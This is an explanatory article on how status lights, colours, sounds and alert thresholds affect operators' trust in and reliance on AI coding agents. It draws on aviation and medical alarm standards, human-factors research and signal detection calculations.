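# How Status Indicators and Alerts Affect Operators' Trust in and Reliance on AI Agents

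## What operators see and how their responses are measured

An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, for example by searching files, running commands or editing code. The operator, the person in charge of the agent, can approve, stop or correct its work but usually sees only a few signals about it on a screen. A status indicator, such as a light, label or progress bar, continuously shows the agent's current state. An alert appears when a monitor (a sensor, a program or another model) detects something that may need attention. Engineers and psychologists studied such signals in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and on product labels, for decades before coding agents used them, and much of the evidence still comes from that research.

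Suppose a developer starts three coding agents. One fixes a bug, one reviews a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and one investigates a test that fails only sometimes. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, which documents a Claude Code screen that lists each coding session in its own row, uses the same three tasks as its example. An hour later, the developer sees a blue "running" beside the bug fix, a green "completed" beside the review and, beside the unreliable test, a request to delete and rebuild the test database.

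The blue and green labels are status indicators, and the pop-up that appeared when the third agent stopped was an alert. The request is a permission prompt, which pauses the agent's work until a person approves or refuses an action. The screen showing all three rows is a dashboard. Such dashboards are becoming common. xAI's *Agent Dashboard in Grok Build* (2026) introduced one in June 2026 and invited users to "step in only when input is needed".

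So far the developer has not read any of the agents' work. Even the short sentence in each row of Claude Code's screen is a second-hand account. According to Anthropic, the row takes its text from the session's recent output while the session is busy, and a small model writes a new summary at the end of each turn.

### Trust and reliance

What the developer does next depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The developer is uncertain because they cannot know whether the review is sound without checking it, and vulnerable because they will have to answer for the code if it is not. Reliance is acting on a system's work or advice without checking it independently. A developer who merges the pull request because the row is green is relying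 on the agent, whether or not they trust it.

Lee and See separated trust from reliance with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Those circumstances include workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill. Someone can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A developer ten minutes from a deadline may merge an AI agent's changes despite doubting them, in which case a count of merged changes would suggest more trust than a questionnaire would. Some researchers had defined trust as a willingness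 or an act, and Lee and See objected that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload and other factors.

Calibration is the match between the operator's trust or confidence and how often the system is right. Trust can exceed the system's capabilities (overtrust) or fall short of them (distrust). Lee and See also asked how finely trust follows differences in capability, which they called resolution, and whether it applies to particular functions. A developer might reasonably trust an agent to run the tests but not to summarise what it changed. A green label that looks the same on a spelling correction and on a change to the payment code gives the developer little help in adjusting trust to the agent's capability or to the particular function.

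In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. They linked poor monitoring to workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state indicators are. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. They said false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A design that makes people more suspicious of automation could prevent misuse but encourage disuse, so an evaluation has to look for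 both.

Overreliance means relying on a system when it is wrong and checking would have been worthwhile. The second condition matters because checking takes time. A developer who doesn't spend an hour inspecting a throwaway script has not obviously made a mistake, even if the script turns out to contain an error. Many experiments omit this condition and count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance.

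Responses to alerts can be further divided into compliance and reliance on silence. Compliance is responding to an alert as though the problem it reports is real, for instance by opening the third session as soon as the pop-up appears. This is sensible only to the extent that alerts are usually true. Researchers call the share of alerts that are true the positive predictive value. Reliance on silence, which researchers who study warnings call simply "reliance", is taking no precaution while no alert is showing. The developer who leaves the bug fix alone all morning because nothing has popped up is relying on silence. A person may comply with alerts often but rarely rely on silence, or the reverse.

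Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

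### From a signal to an action

A signal can fail to change what an operator does for different reasons. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his co-workers sorted these into stages in their communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must notice the message, understand it, hold beliefs that support it, feel motivated and act. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), divide noticing into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there, and add the influence of surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe C-HIP as one of several models of how people respond to warnings, and Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used it to organise a survey of research on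 workplace warnings.

The model is useful for finding the stage at which a signal failed, and the three agents include an example for every stage. It does not predict how many people will drop out at each one. It was also developed from work on warning labels and signs, so it may not fit a green "completed" as well, since that is not a warning.

Operators have to notice an alert before they can respond to it. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were working with. Agents' alerts, however, tend to appear away from the operator's task. In the developer tool Warp, pop-ups disappear after a few seconds and only two can show at once, so a new one replaces the oldest, according to Warp's *Agent Notifications*. A developer who steps away could miss the database request. Warp also keeps a list of past notifications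 and puts a badge on the tab, so the message isn't lost, but the developer has to go and look for it.

A developer who sees the signal may still misread it, because its meaning depends on the tool. In Band's *Agent Status Monitoring*, a pulsing blue or green dot marks an agent at work. In AgentsRoom, another program for running coding agents, green marks a finished task, while CACD's *Status Detection* uses green for an agent that is idle and waiting for instructions. Someone who moves between these programs could mistake a busy agent for a finished one. Text labels can also mislead. Anthropic notes that the "Completed" group in Claude Code's list includes failed and stopped sessions as well as successful ones. The icon's colour distinguishes them, but a developer who reads only the heading will miss the difference. Warp warns that when one agent hands parts of a job to others, the parent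 agent can finish successfully while a child agent is still running or has failed.

A developer may understand a signal and still doubt it, sometimes with good reason. Superset's *Agent Status & Notifications*, the documentation for a similar tool, explains how to clear a label that still reads "running" after the user has force-quit the agent. A developer who has not encountered this fault will wait for an agent that is no longer running. After encountering it, the developer may doubt the next "running" label even when it is correct.

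Motivation to check depends largely on how much effort checking takes and how much it could save. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely less when the right answer is worth much more than the effort, as in checking an email to a boss, than when the answer matters little, as in judging the mood of a tweet. Our developer may know that the green review deserves a second look but still have two other agents waiting. Warning research suggests that stating consequences explicitly helps. Wogalter and colleagues contrast "Severe lung injury can result" with "You could be injured", and report that more explicit warnings are associated with a better understanding of the hazard and a stronger intention to be careful. When a permission prompt shows only a database command, the developer has to work out the consequence.

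An operator who tries to answer an agent's request can still fail to do so. Claude Code lets a user preview a session and type a reply without opening it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a reply does not answer a permission prompt but waits in a queue, and the user has to open the session to approve or refuse. An earlier version of the page listed a typed reply as one way to answer. A developer used to answering that way would type "no, keep the database", believe the matter settled, and later find the agent still paused.

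### What the usual measures can miss

Researchers usually see only parts of this sequence. They measure attitudes with questionnaires, asking participants to rate their trust, their confidence in a decision or the usefulness of the system. Studies often combine these ratings with behavioural measures. Ratings are easy to collect and are the direct way to learn what someone thinks of a display, but they are a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which does not show what they do when it is wrong.

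Behavioural measures often start with agreement, the share of cases in which the person accepts the system's output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) object that agreement cannot distinguish a person who relied on the system from one who independently reached the same answer. Accuracy, the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review (16 of the 22 studies), has a different weakness. For example, two developers might each judge 20 results from an agent, 16 right and 4 wrong.

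| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Results accepted | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong results accepted | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Right results rejected | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Both developers are correct 80% of the time. Developer A accepts every result, while Developer B rejects every wrong result but also rejects four good ones. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would find no difference between them. One who reported only how often they accepted wrong results would prefer B, even if redoing the four good results was worse than accepting the wrong ones.

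*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with 131 students, shows why researchers need to count both how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice. The students chose vehicles for 200 missions with a computer adviser that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On the less confident trials, these students rejected more of the wrong advice, which by itself would have made the "somewhat" label look like an improvement, but they also accepted less of the right advice. Over the whole experiment, the confidence labels made no difference to accuracy.

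Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the same experiment, decisions slowed when the adviser was less confident, which is consistent with people checking more. But fuller information about the adviser's reasoning made decisions faster and more accurate. A quick approval may therefore result from a clear display or from an operator who has stopped reading, and a slow one may result from careful thought, confusion or an interruption by another agent.

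Switching measures try to isolate the system's influence. The participant answers alone, sees the advice and may then revise. The switch fraction is the share of answers that change. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A developer who expects a job to take 10 hours, gets an estimate of 20 from the agent and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Neither this weight nor the rate of agreement depends on whether the advice was good, so a newer pair of measures takes that into account. The first is how often people switch when they began wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they keep their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. Both exclude cases where the person and the agent agreed from the start, because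 those coincidences inflate the rate of agreement.

These measures require participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected one. Operators of agents rarely have such an answer, since a developer who delegates a bug fix, for example, does so to avoid writing it. Asking for an independent attempt first may also make people think harder than they otherwise would, so that experiments show less overreliance than occurs in ordinary work.

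In a planted-error study, the experimenter puts known mistakes into the system's work and records who finds them, which comes closer to the operator's real situation. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such studies for language models. They suggest comparing how often people rely on the output with how often it is correct, and recording whether people verified anything. That record is important because a developer who missed an error may never have opened the file, or may have read it closely and not seen the fault. Only the first is reliance as defined above. A log showing that the file was open does not prove that anyone read it. The frequency of errors can also distort results. In the vehicle experiment, one recommendation in four was wrong, and people who meet errors that often may stay more watchful than an operator whose agent fails once a month.

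Reliance on agents is harder to measure than the reliance studied in most older experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures assume a single recommendation to accept or reject, with a known correct answer, whereas people work with language models over many exchanges and accept some parts while rejecting others. A developer may accept the agent's diagnosis of a bug but rewrite its repair. One of their proposals is to measure how much the final version differs from the agent's draft. This captures partial use, but a perfect repair that the developer inspected and left unchanged scores the same as a bad one that nobody read, so this measure also needs a record of whether the developer checked the work. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Lay people and crowd workers have less to lose from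 a wrong answer than a developer who must maintain the code, so their rates of overreliance may not apply to developers.

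## Colour, shape, motion and sound

The developer's third agent could use grey text, a red box, or a red box with a loud tone to ask for permission to delete and rebuild the test database. The request and the right answer would be the same in each case. Designers vary the presentation because it affects how soon people notice a signal and how urgent they think it is. It may also affect how much people trust the agent, but experiments on colour and sound have usually not measured trust.

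Besides trust and compliance, a researcher could measure how dangerous the command seems (perceived hazard) and how long the developer takes to open the session. These responses need not change together. A red box might bring the developer to the session ten seconds sooner without making them read the command more carefully. It might also raise both perceived hazard and trust, by making the command look dangerous and the agent look prudent for having asked.

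### Colour and perceived hazard

Much of the evidence on colour and hazard comes from warning signs and labels. Researchers put a signal word, such as CAUTION, WARNING or DANGER, on a coloured background and ask people how hazardous the result seems. On average, people rate red as the most hazardous colour, followed by orange, yellow and white. They rate DANGER above WARNING and WARNING above CAUTION. They agree much more on pairing DANGER with red than on which colours suit CAUTION and WARNING.

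Some standards nevertheless pair each signal word with a colour. In *Association of colors with warning signal words*, Griffith and Leonard tested such pairings with 261 college students. Participants gave the first thing that came to mind (free association) and rated words or colours on scales between opposite adjectives (the semantic differential). The results gave little support to the pairings that standards organisations had suggested. According to Griffith and Leonard, those organisations had not based their hazard colours on empirical studies.

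Red is therefore the only colour that designers can expect most newcomers to read roughly as intended. If a dashboard uses yellow for a waiting agent and orange for a failed one, many users may not recognise orange as the more serious state.

Ratings also don't measure what people would do. None of these experiments changed only the hue of an AI agent's status light and then measured trust or reliance, so they don't show whether people would trust a blue "running" label more than a purple one, or whether developers would check the agent's work less often after seeing the blue one.

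### Colour codes in cockpits and hospitals

Regulators fix the meaning of an amber light in advance, so airline pilots do not have to guess it. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration still lists as active, explains the code for large aeroplanes. Alerts fall into three classes according to how soon the crew must know and act. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness but a less urgent response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a response later.

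ISO's *Anaesthesia and respiratory care alarm signals* (1992), a standard for machines that anaesthetise patients or help them breathe, uses a similar scale and adds a flash rate to each colour.

| Class of alert | Flight deck | Anaesthesia and respiratory equipment (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, or high priority | Red | Red, flashing 1.4 to 2.8 times a second |
| Caution, or medium priority | Amber or yellow | Yellow, flashing 0.4 to 0.8 times a second |
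| Advisory, or low priority | Any colour except red or green | Yellow, steady |

The circular excludes green from advisories because green usually indicates that conditions are normal, and an advisory reports that something is not. US rules for large helicopters go further and, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights*, assign green to "safe operation lights". (What green does to people's willingness to check is a subject of its own.)

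The FAA first proposed to keep red, green, amber and yellow out of advisories, but its final *Flightcrew Alerting* rule (2010) excludes only red and green. The circular still recommends a separate colour for advisories. A manufacturer that uses the same colour for cautions and advisories has to add another cue that makes them easy to tell apart.

The FAA also restricts the use of red, amber and yellow on the rest of the flight deck. It is concerned that crews who constantly see these colours used for ordinary purposes will become desensitised to them, take longer to interpret a real alert and make more mistakes. A manufacturer that wants to use red for something other than an alert has to show an operational need. Weather radar and terrain displays are accepted exceptions, where the colours still mark something the pilot should avoid. The colours must also keep the same meaning across the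 engine, navigation and other displays. AI agent tools have no shared colour code, as the conflicting uses of green showed.

The database request would not be red under the FAA's definitions, because the agent has stopped and nothing happens to the database while the developer finishes another task. Red would be appropriate if the agent had already begun to delete the wrong database. A designer might still choose red for the request because a deletion is hard to undo, but the colour would then show how serious the consequences are rather than how soon to respond. Using red for both is risky because operators need to act quickly in an emergency but read a destructive command slowly.

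The hospital flash rates help staff tell alarms apart when they cannot distinguish the colours from across the room. Even the slowest flash that ISO allows for a high-priority alarm, 1.4 times a second, is nearly twice as fast as the fastest it allows for a medium-priority one. ISO also requires a test in which a person stands 4 metres from the display, both straight in front of it and 30 degrees to either side, and correctly distinguishes high from medium priority. This matters because several ventilators in a large intensive care unit may sound alarms at once, and a nurse has to decide from a distance which one to answer first.

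The IEC (2003), the international standards body for electrical equipment, replaced ISO's series with IEC 60601-1-8 but kept the viewing distance of 4 metres. Har-El's *Visual alarm signals*, an annotated copy of the relevant clause, explains that staff need to recognise an alarm's priority from that distance, but not its cause. A similar arrangement would suit an agent dashboard, where a developer could see from across the room that one agent needs an answer soon, then walk over to read the question.

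According to the consultancy Johner Institute, the 2020 amendment to the IEC standard requires alarm lights to flash and advisory lights to stay on. The amendment classes advisories as information for staff, not as alarms. ISO's older table, however, gave a steady light to its lowest class of alarm. Staff who use equipment of different ages may therefore see steady lights with slightly different meanings.

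Hospitals also apply these colours to the output of AI models. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* describes a monitoring screen that shows each patient's risk of cardiac arrest as a number from 0 to 100, updated every 30 minutes. The system has two alarm limits, for example 40 and 70, and its designers followed a medical design standard in using yellow for caution and red for danger. Nurses already associate those colours with measured events, such as a fall in oxygen. A red border around a forecast conveys the same urgency about an event that may never happen, so the forecast's accuracy matters more. How people respond to colours that show a model's confidence depends on how many levels there are and what each one means.

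### The dark flight deck

A colour stands out only if most of the display lacks it. *The Signal Rail* (Grella, 2026) traces one application of this idea to design guidelines that Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed wrote for the FAA in 1981. The guidelines called for a quiet, dark flight deck while all systems operate normally, with no alerts unless safety or operation requires them. Airbus follows the same rule for its overhead panel and calls it "lights out". A pilot who sees one lit lamp on a dark panel can tell that it deserves attention without comparing it with other lamps.

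Unlike a dark cockpit panel, which lights up only when something needs attention, most agent dashboards show a label or a moving dot on every row even when nothing is wrong. Removing those signals would make the database request easier to spot, but the developer could no longer tell a working agent from one that has silently crashed, because both would appear as a blank row. An unlit lamp on a dark panel can likewise mean that the system is normal or that the lamp has failed, and pilots who rely on the lamp may not notice the difference.

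If a display stays dark unless something is wrong, operators can mistake failed or muted alerts for normal operation. Aviation addresses this partly by letting crews check the alerting system itself. The FAA circular tells designers to provide a way to test the master warning and caution lights. Crews may suppress the attention-getting part of an alert that a fault has triggered, but the FAA (2022) requires a clear and unmistakable indication that they have done so. It also requires manufacturers to place the suppression control where a pilot will not operate it by accident or reflex. A dark dashboard for AI agents would need equivalent features, such as a visible time of last contact with each agent and a notice when the user has muted its alerts.

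### Urgency in sound

Operators can miss a light when they are looking elsewhere, so the FAA requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. An advisory normally needs only one. Sound interrupts whatever a person is doing, so it suits the few conditions that need immediate attention. The FAA recommends against using an attention-getting master sound for advisories.

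Designers try to match how urgent a sound seems to how urgent the situation is, a practice known as urgency mapping. In general, a sound seems more urgent when it is faster, higher in pitch or repeated more often. The 2020 version of the medical standard indicates urgency by the number of notes. *Re-Sounding Alarms* describes a single note for low urgency, three notes for medium and a pattern of ten for high. Nurses can tell one note from ten without perfect pitch or a memory for melodies.

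In the 2020 version, the notes, called an auditory pointer, convey urgency, and a second sound, called an auditory icon, identifies the source by resembling something connected with the problem. Johner Institute lists a heartbeat for cardiovascular alarms, a whistling kettle for temperature and a shaken pill bottle for drug delivery. Earlier medical alarms conveyed much of this information with five-note melodies, which *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* reports clinicians found hard to learn and recognise. Auditory icons are easier to remember because staff can connect the sound to its meaning, whereas an ordinary tone has no relation to the function it represents, according to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*.

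An AI agent could easily use pointer sounds, such as one soft note for a finished task and three for a question that blocks the work. Auditory icons would be harder to find, because few everyday sounds resemble a request to rebuild a database. Speech is a possible substitute, and *Responding to clinical alarms* says that voice warnings can outperform auditory icons. But a developer in a shared office may not want every agent to announce its problems aloud.

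If a sound seems more urgent than the situation, people interrupt useful work for little reason. A coding tool that plays the same sharp tone for a finished spelling correction and a failed deployment makes it hard for the developer to tell which one matters. After enough unnecessary interruptions, the developer may delay responding to the tone even when a deployment has failed. If a sound seems less urgent than the situation, the operator may finish a paragraph or a conversation before looking. Both problems can occur when every alert is accurate, so counting correct and incorrect alerts would not reveal them.

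An alert can sound too urgent, even in an emergency. The FAA advises against a warning voice that conveys tension or panic, partly because crews from different cultures may interpret it differently. It also warns against sounds loud enough to interfere with the required action, and suggests letting their volume rise over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling the crew. Studies disagree on how many distinct tones people can use, but the FAA concludes that there should be fewer than ten. Each should differ from the rest in more than one respect, such as pitch and rhythm.

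### Why colour needs a second cue

Some people cannot distinguish red from green, so they cannot tell failed agents from finished ones when the status dots differ only in colour. Screens can cause the same problem for everyone. Most head-up displays, which project flight information into the pilot's forward view, have a single colour, so they cannot show a red warning beside an amber caution. The FAA instead asks manufacturers to use differences in shape, position, size, brightness or outline. Agent tools that run in a terminal, a text-only window, can have the same limit when a user turns colour off.

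An operator writing code sees the edge of a dashboard only in peripheral vision, where a change of hue alone is easy to miss and flashing helps. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* concludes that a medium contrast of 7:1 and a flash rate of two per second are enough for continuous work. With those settings, visibility reached at least 90% for objects directly above, below or to the side of the centre, and it did not decline over the session. The strongest settings did not necessarily do better and could tire users, so the study recommends high contrast only for short, critical alerts.

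Flashing red carries a further risk. Deep red flashes can provoke a reaction in people with photosensitive epilepsy even when the brightness hardly changes, as *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains. Two sets of guidelines call a red saturated when

R / (R + G + B) ≥ 0.8

where R, G and B are the linear intensities of the screen's red, green and blue light, each between 0 and 1. Pure red, with no green or blue, scores 1. A designer can lower the value by mixing in some green and blue, or keep the red box still and let another element move.

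### Light codes that users have to learn

The meaning of a light's motion or shape is not obvious either. Amazon's Echo speakers combine the colour of a light ring with a pattern, so that blue pointing in one direction means listening, alternating blue means thinking and pulsing yellow means that a notification is waiting. Kunchay and Abdullah tested how well 1,006 smart-speaker users understood such light behaviours. Grella reports that the users correctly identified only about 37% of the behaviours tested, so everyday use had not taught them what most of the signals meant.

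A single light may be able to convey only a few distinct messages. In an earlier study by Harrison and colleagues, which Grella also describes, designers created 24 patterns for varying one small light over time and tried to convey eleven states of a device. People's interpretations fell into only five distinguishable categories. None of the patterns worked well for showing that the device was unable to do something, which an operator particularly needs to know about an agent.

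Adding direction does not necessarily solve the problem. Nissan designed a strip of light that moved to show pedestrians what an automated car was about to do, but survey respondents took the direction to mean the opposite of what its designers intended. In a separate study of light strips on cars, moving patterns did no better than simpler ones.

Results were better for a robot that had fewer states to signal. Baraka and Veloso, whose work Grella calls the closest to the Signal Rail, grouped a mobile robot's states into three kinds: progress towards a goal, an interruption and waiting for human help. Their lights improved how accurately people watching videos understood the robot by 19 percentage points, and in a field experiment they more than doubled the help that bystanders gave. The small number of states may have contributed, and so may the setting, because a light on a robot stuck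 in front of a closed door has a context that a dot on a dashboard lacks. The field experiment also measured behaviour, though it measured whether people responded to a request, not whether they relied on the robot's work.

### The Signal Rail

Agent tools have used motion sparingly. Grella surveyed several in August 2026 and found that OpenAI's Codex command-line program used the same spinning symbol for five state labels, including "working", "waiting" and "thinking". Google's Gemini program had one spinner, which froze while the program waited for confirmation. Two add-on monitors, Codemux and tmux-agent-indicator, distinguished states by colour. In every case, users had to read the words or learn the colours to know the exact state.

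The Signal Rail is a design for a single terminal row that gives each of twelve states its own pattern. The left 28% of the row represents input, the middle 44% processing and the right 28% output or action. Movement to the right shows that work is going forward, while movement to the left appears only when the agent returns control to the user or withdraws an operation.

| State | What appears on the rail |
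|---|---|
| Idle | One still marker in the middle |
| Listening | A shape on the left grows and shrinks with the user's voice |
| Captured | The shape on the left collapses into a compact block |
| Thinking | A bright head crosses the middle from left to right and never bounces back |
| Speaking | Short bursts start at the output boundary and travel right |
| Acting | The row fills as a tool reports progress, or a short packet moves if progress is unknown |
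| Waiting | Everything freezes except one pulsing marker |
| Needs input | Two markers alternate and hand control to the left |
| Complete | One sweep crosses to the right, then the row stays still |
| Warning | A fixed pattern pulses twice without moving |
| Error | The row fills, goes blank and settles into a pattern with gaps |
| Interrupted | Movement stops, retreats to the left and leaves a sharp mark |

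Colour repeats some of these distinctions, but no two states differ only in hue. A completed task leaves an unbroken row and an error leaves a broken one, so a user can tell them apart in black and white. A text label stays beside the rail for anyone who has not learned the patterns. The design also forbids showing progress that has not happened.

The rail adapts the dark flight deck to a screen. When idle, it shows a still, unbroken line, and a blank gap indicates a break. This removes some of the ambiguity of a dark panel, but not all of it, because a rail that has stopped updating could show the same still line.

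When two states compete, the rules give an error precedence over a request for input, and a request for input precedence over ordinary work. An error pattern remains until the user acknowledges it. But in the working version, built into a voice assistant, "needs input" changes to "idle" after about 15 seconds without a reply. That may be reasonable for a spoken conversation, since the user has probably walked away. It would suit our developer poorly in a coding agent, because they could come back from a short break to find an idle display and a database request that still needs an answer.

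Grella's voice assistant implements eleven of the twelve states, leaving out "warning" because it has no real source of warnings. It also lacks the planned transitions between patterns, such as a captured block that moves into the processing zone to show that thinking follows from what the user said. Screen readers either skip the rail or read the names of its symbols, so blind users would need a separate text channel.

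Nobody has yet tested the rail with users, and Grella hypothesises that people can learn to identify its states without the label. The smart-speaker result gives some reason to doubt this, since twelve patterns are a lot to remember, but the rail's fixed zones and permanent label may make its patterns easier to learn than those of a coloured ring. Grella proposes a study comparing the rail with an ordinary spinner, each with and without a label and in colour, monochrome and plain text. It would measure how accurately and quickly people name the state at first sight, after practice and after a delay. These measures would not capture reliance, since someone could name all twelve states correctly and still merge a faulty change without reading it.

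## False alarms, misses and the choice of alert threshold

The evidence a monitor uses to decide whether to issue an alert is often ambiguous. A command that deletes a database, for example, can be a disaster or routine housekeeping. The strength of evidence that triggers an alert is the monitor's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts the developer over more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without making the monitor any better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

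### How often an alert is right

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, describes a monitor by two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Neither rate tells the developer how likely a particular alert is to be true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which there is a problem. With p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

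PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of cases that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases without an alert in which nothing is wrong, follows in the same way:

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Suppose the developer's agents take 1,000 actions in a week and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The developer could use either of two monitors. They are about equally good at separating harmful actions from harmless ones, so they differ mainly in alert threshold. The table shows averages over many such weeks, so some counts are fractions.

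| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 49.5 of 990 | 9.9 of 990 |
| PPV | 9 / 58.5 = 15% | 7 / 16.9 = 41% |
| NPV | 940.5 / 941.5 = 99.9% | 980.1 / 983.1 = 99.7% |

If 1% of an AI agent's actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions will produce alerts that are about 85% false. In 1,000 actions, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives an example of a much worse monitor, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 57% because 40 of the 100 cases in the example are real problems. Schuler notes that experimenters usually make problems more common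 than they are in real work. People in a laboratory therefore tend to see a higher share of correct alerts than a developer would get from the same monitor.

Both NPVs look excellent largely because 99% of the actions are harmless to begin with. An NPV of 99.9% here means one missed harmful action, and 99.7% means three.

### When checking an alert pays

Let c be the cost of checking an alert and L the loss that the check would avert if the alert is true. On average, checking pays when

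PPV × L > c

If a check takes five minutes, an alert from the low-threshold monitor is worth checking whenever a harmful action would take more than about 33 minutes to repair. Recovering from the deletion of the wrong database would take far longer. A developer who ignores these alerts because most of them are false would lose time overall.

By the same reasoning, checking actions that raise no alert is worthwhile only when (1 − NPV) × L exceeds c. If each check takes five minutes, a harmful action would have to cause a loss of about 78 hours to justify checking all such actions with the low-threshold monitor, or about 27 hours with the high-threshold monitor.

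A monitor can have the wrong threshold even if its alerts are worth checking on average. Compared with the high-threshold monitor, the low-threshold one issues about 42 more alerts per 1,000 actions and catches two more harmful actions. Checking the extra alerts takes about 208 minutes, or 104 minutes for each additional catch. If a missed harmful action loses the developer an hour, the low-threshold monitor's alerts are still worth checking, but the developer would be better off with the high-threshold monitor.

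Signal detection theory turns this comparison into a formula for the best threshold. The monitor should alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If a check takes 5 minutes and a miss loses an hour, a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a hit saves 55. The best β is therefore 99 × 5/55, or 9. If a miss loses ten hours, the best β falls to about 0.8, and the monitor should flag even actions that look slightly more typical of harmless work.

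Designers therefore have to weigh how common problems are, how much harm each error does and how much each correct response helps, as *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) also points out. But the formula assumes that the operator handles each alert equally well wherever the threshold is set. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a monitor together outperform the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. So the best threshold for a monitor working alone may be a poor choice when the monitor reports to a busy developer.

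### Meyer's distinction and its tests

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students classified items in a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warning was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, one corresponding to compliance with its warnings and the other to reliance on its silence.

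According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Meyer's 2004 analysis holds that a rational operator's compliance should depend on PPV but not NPV, and their reliance on silence should depend on NPV but not PPV. For example, the harmful actions that a monitor has missed have no bearing on whether the developer should open one of its alerts.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested the effects of misses and false alarms on pilots who flew a simulated drone while an auditory alert helped them watch four gauges. More misses affected only how much pilots relied on the alert's silence. More false alarms seemed to affect both this reliance and how pilots responded when the alert sounded, but Dixon and colleagues say the measures were too insensitive to establish this. Schuler reads the same experiment as showing that the effects of misses and false alarms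 were relatively independent.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and recorded where they looked (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 2005). The pilots flew to targets, searched the ground and watched for ten system failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had aids that the experimenters described as 60% reliable. One of these aids gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

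| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first look at the gauges after an alert (with no aid, after a failure), high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

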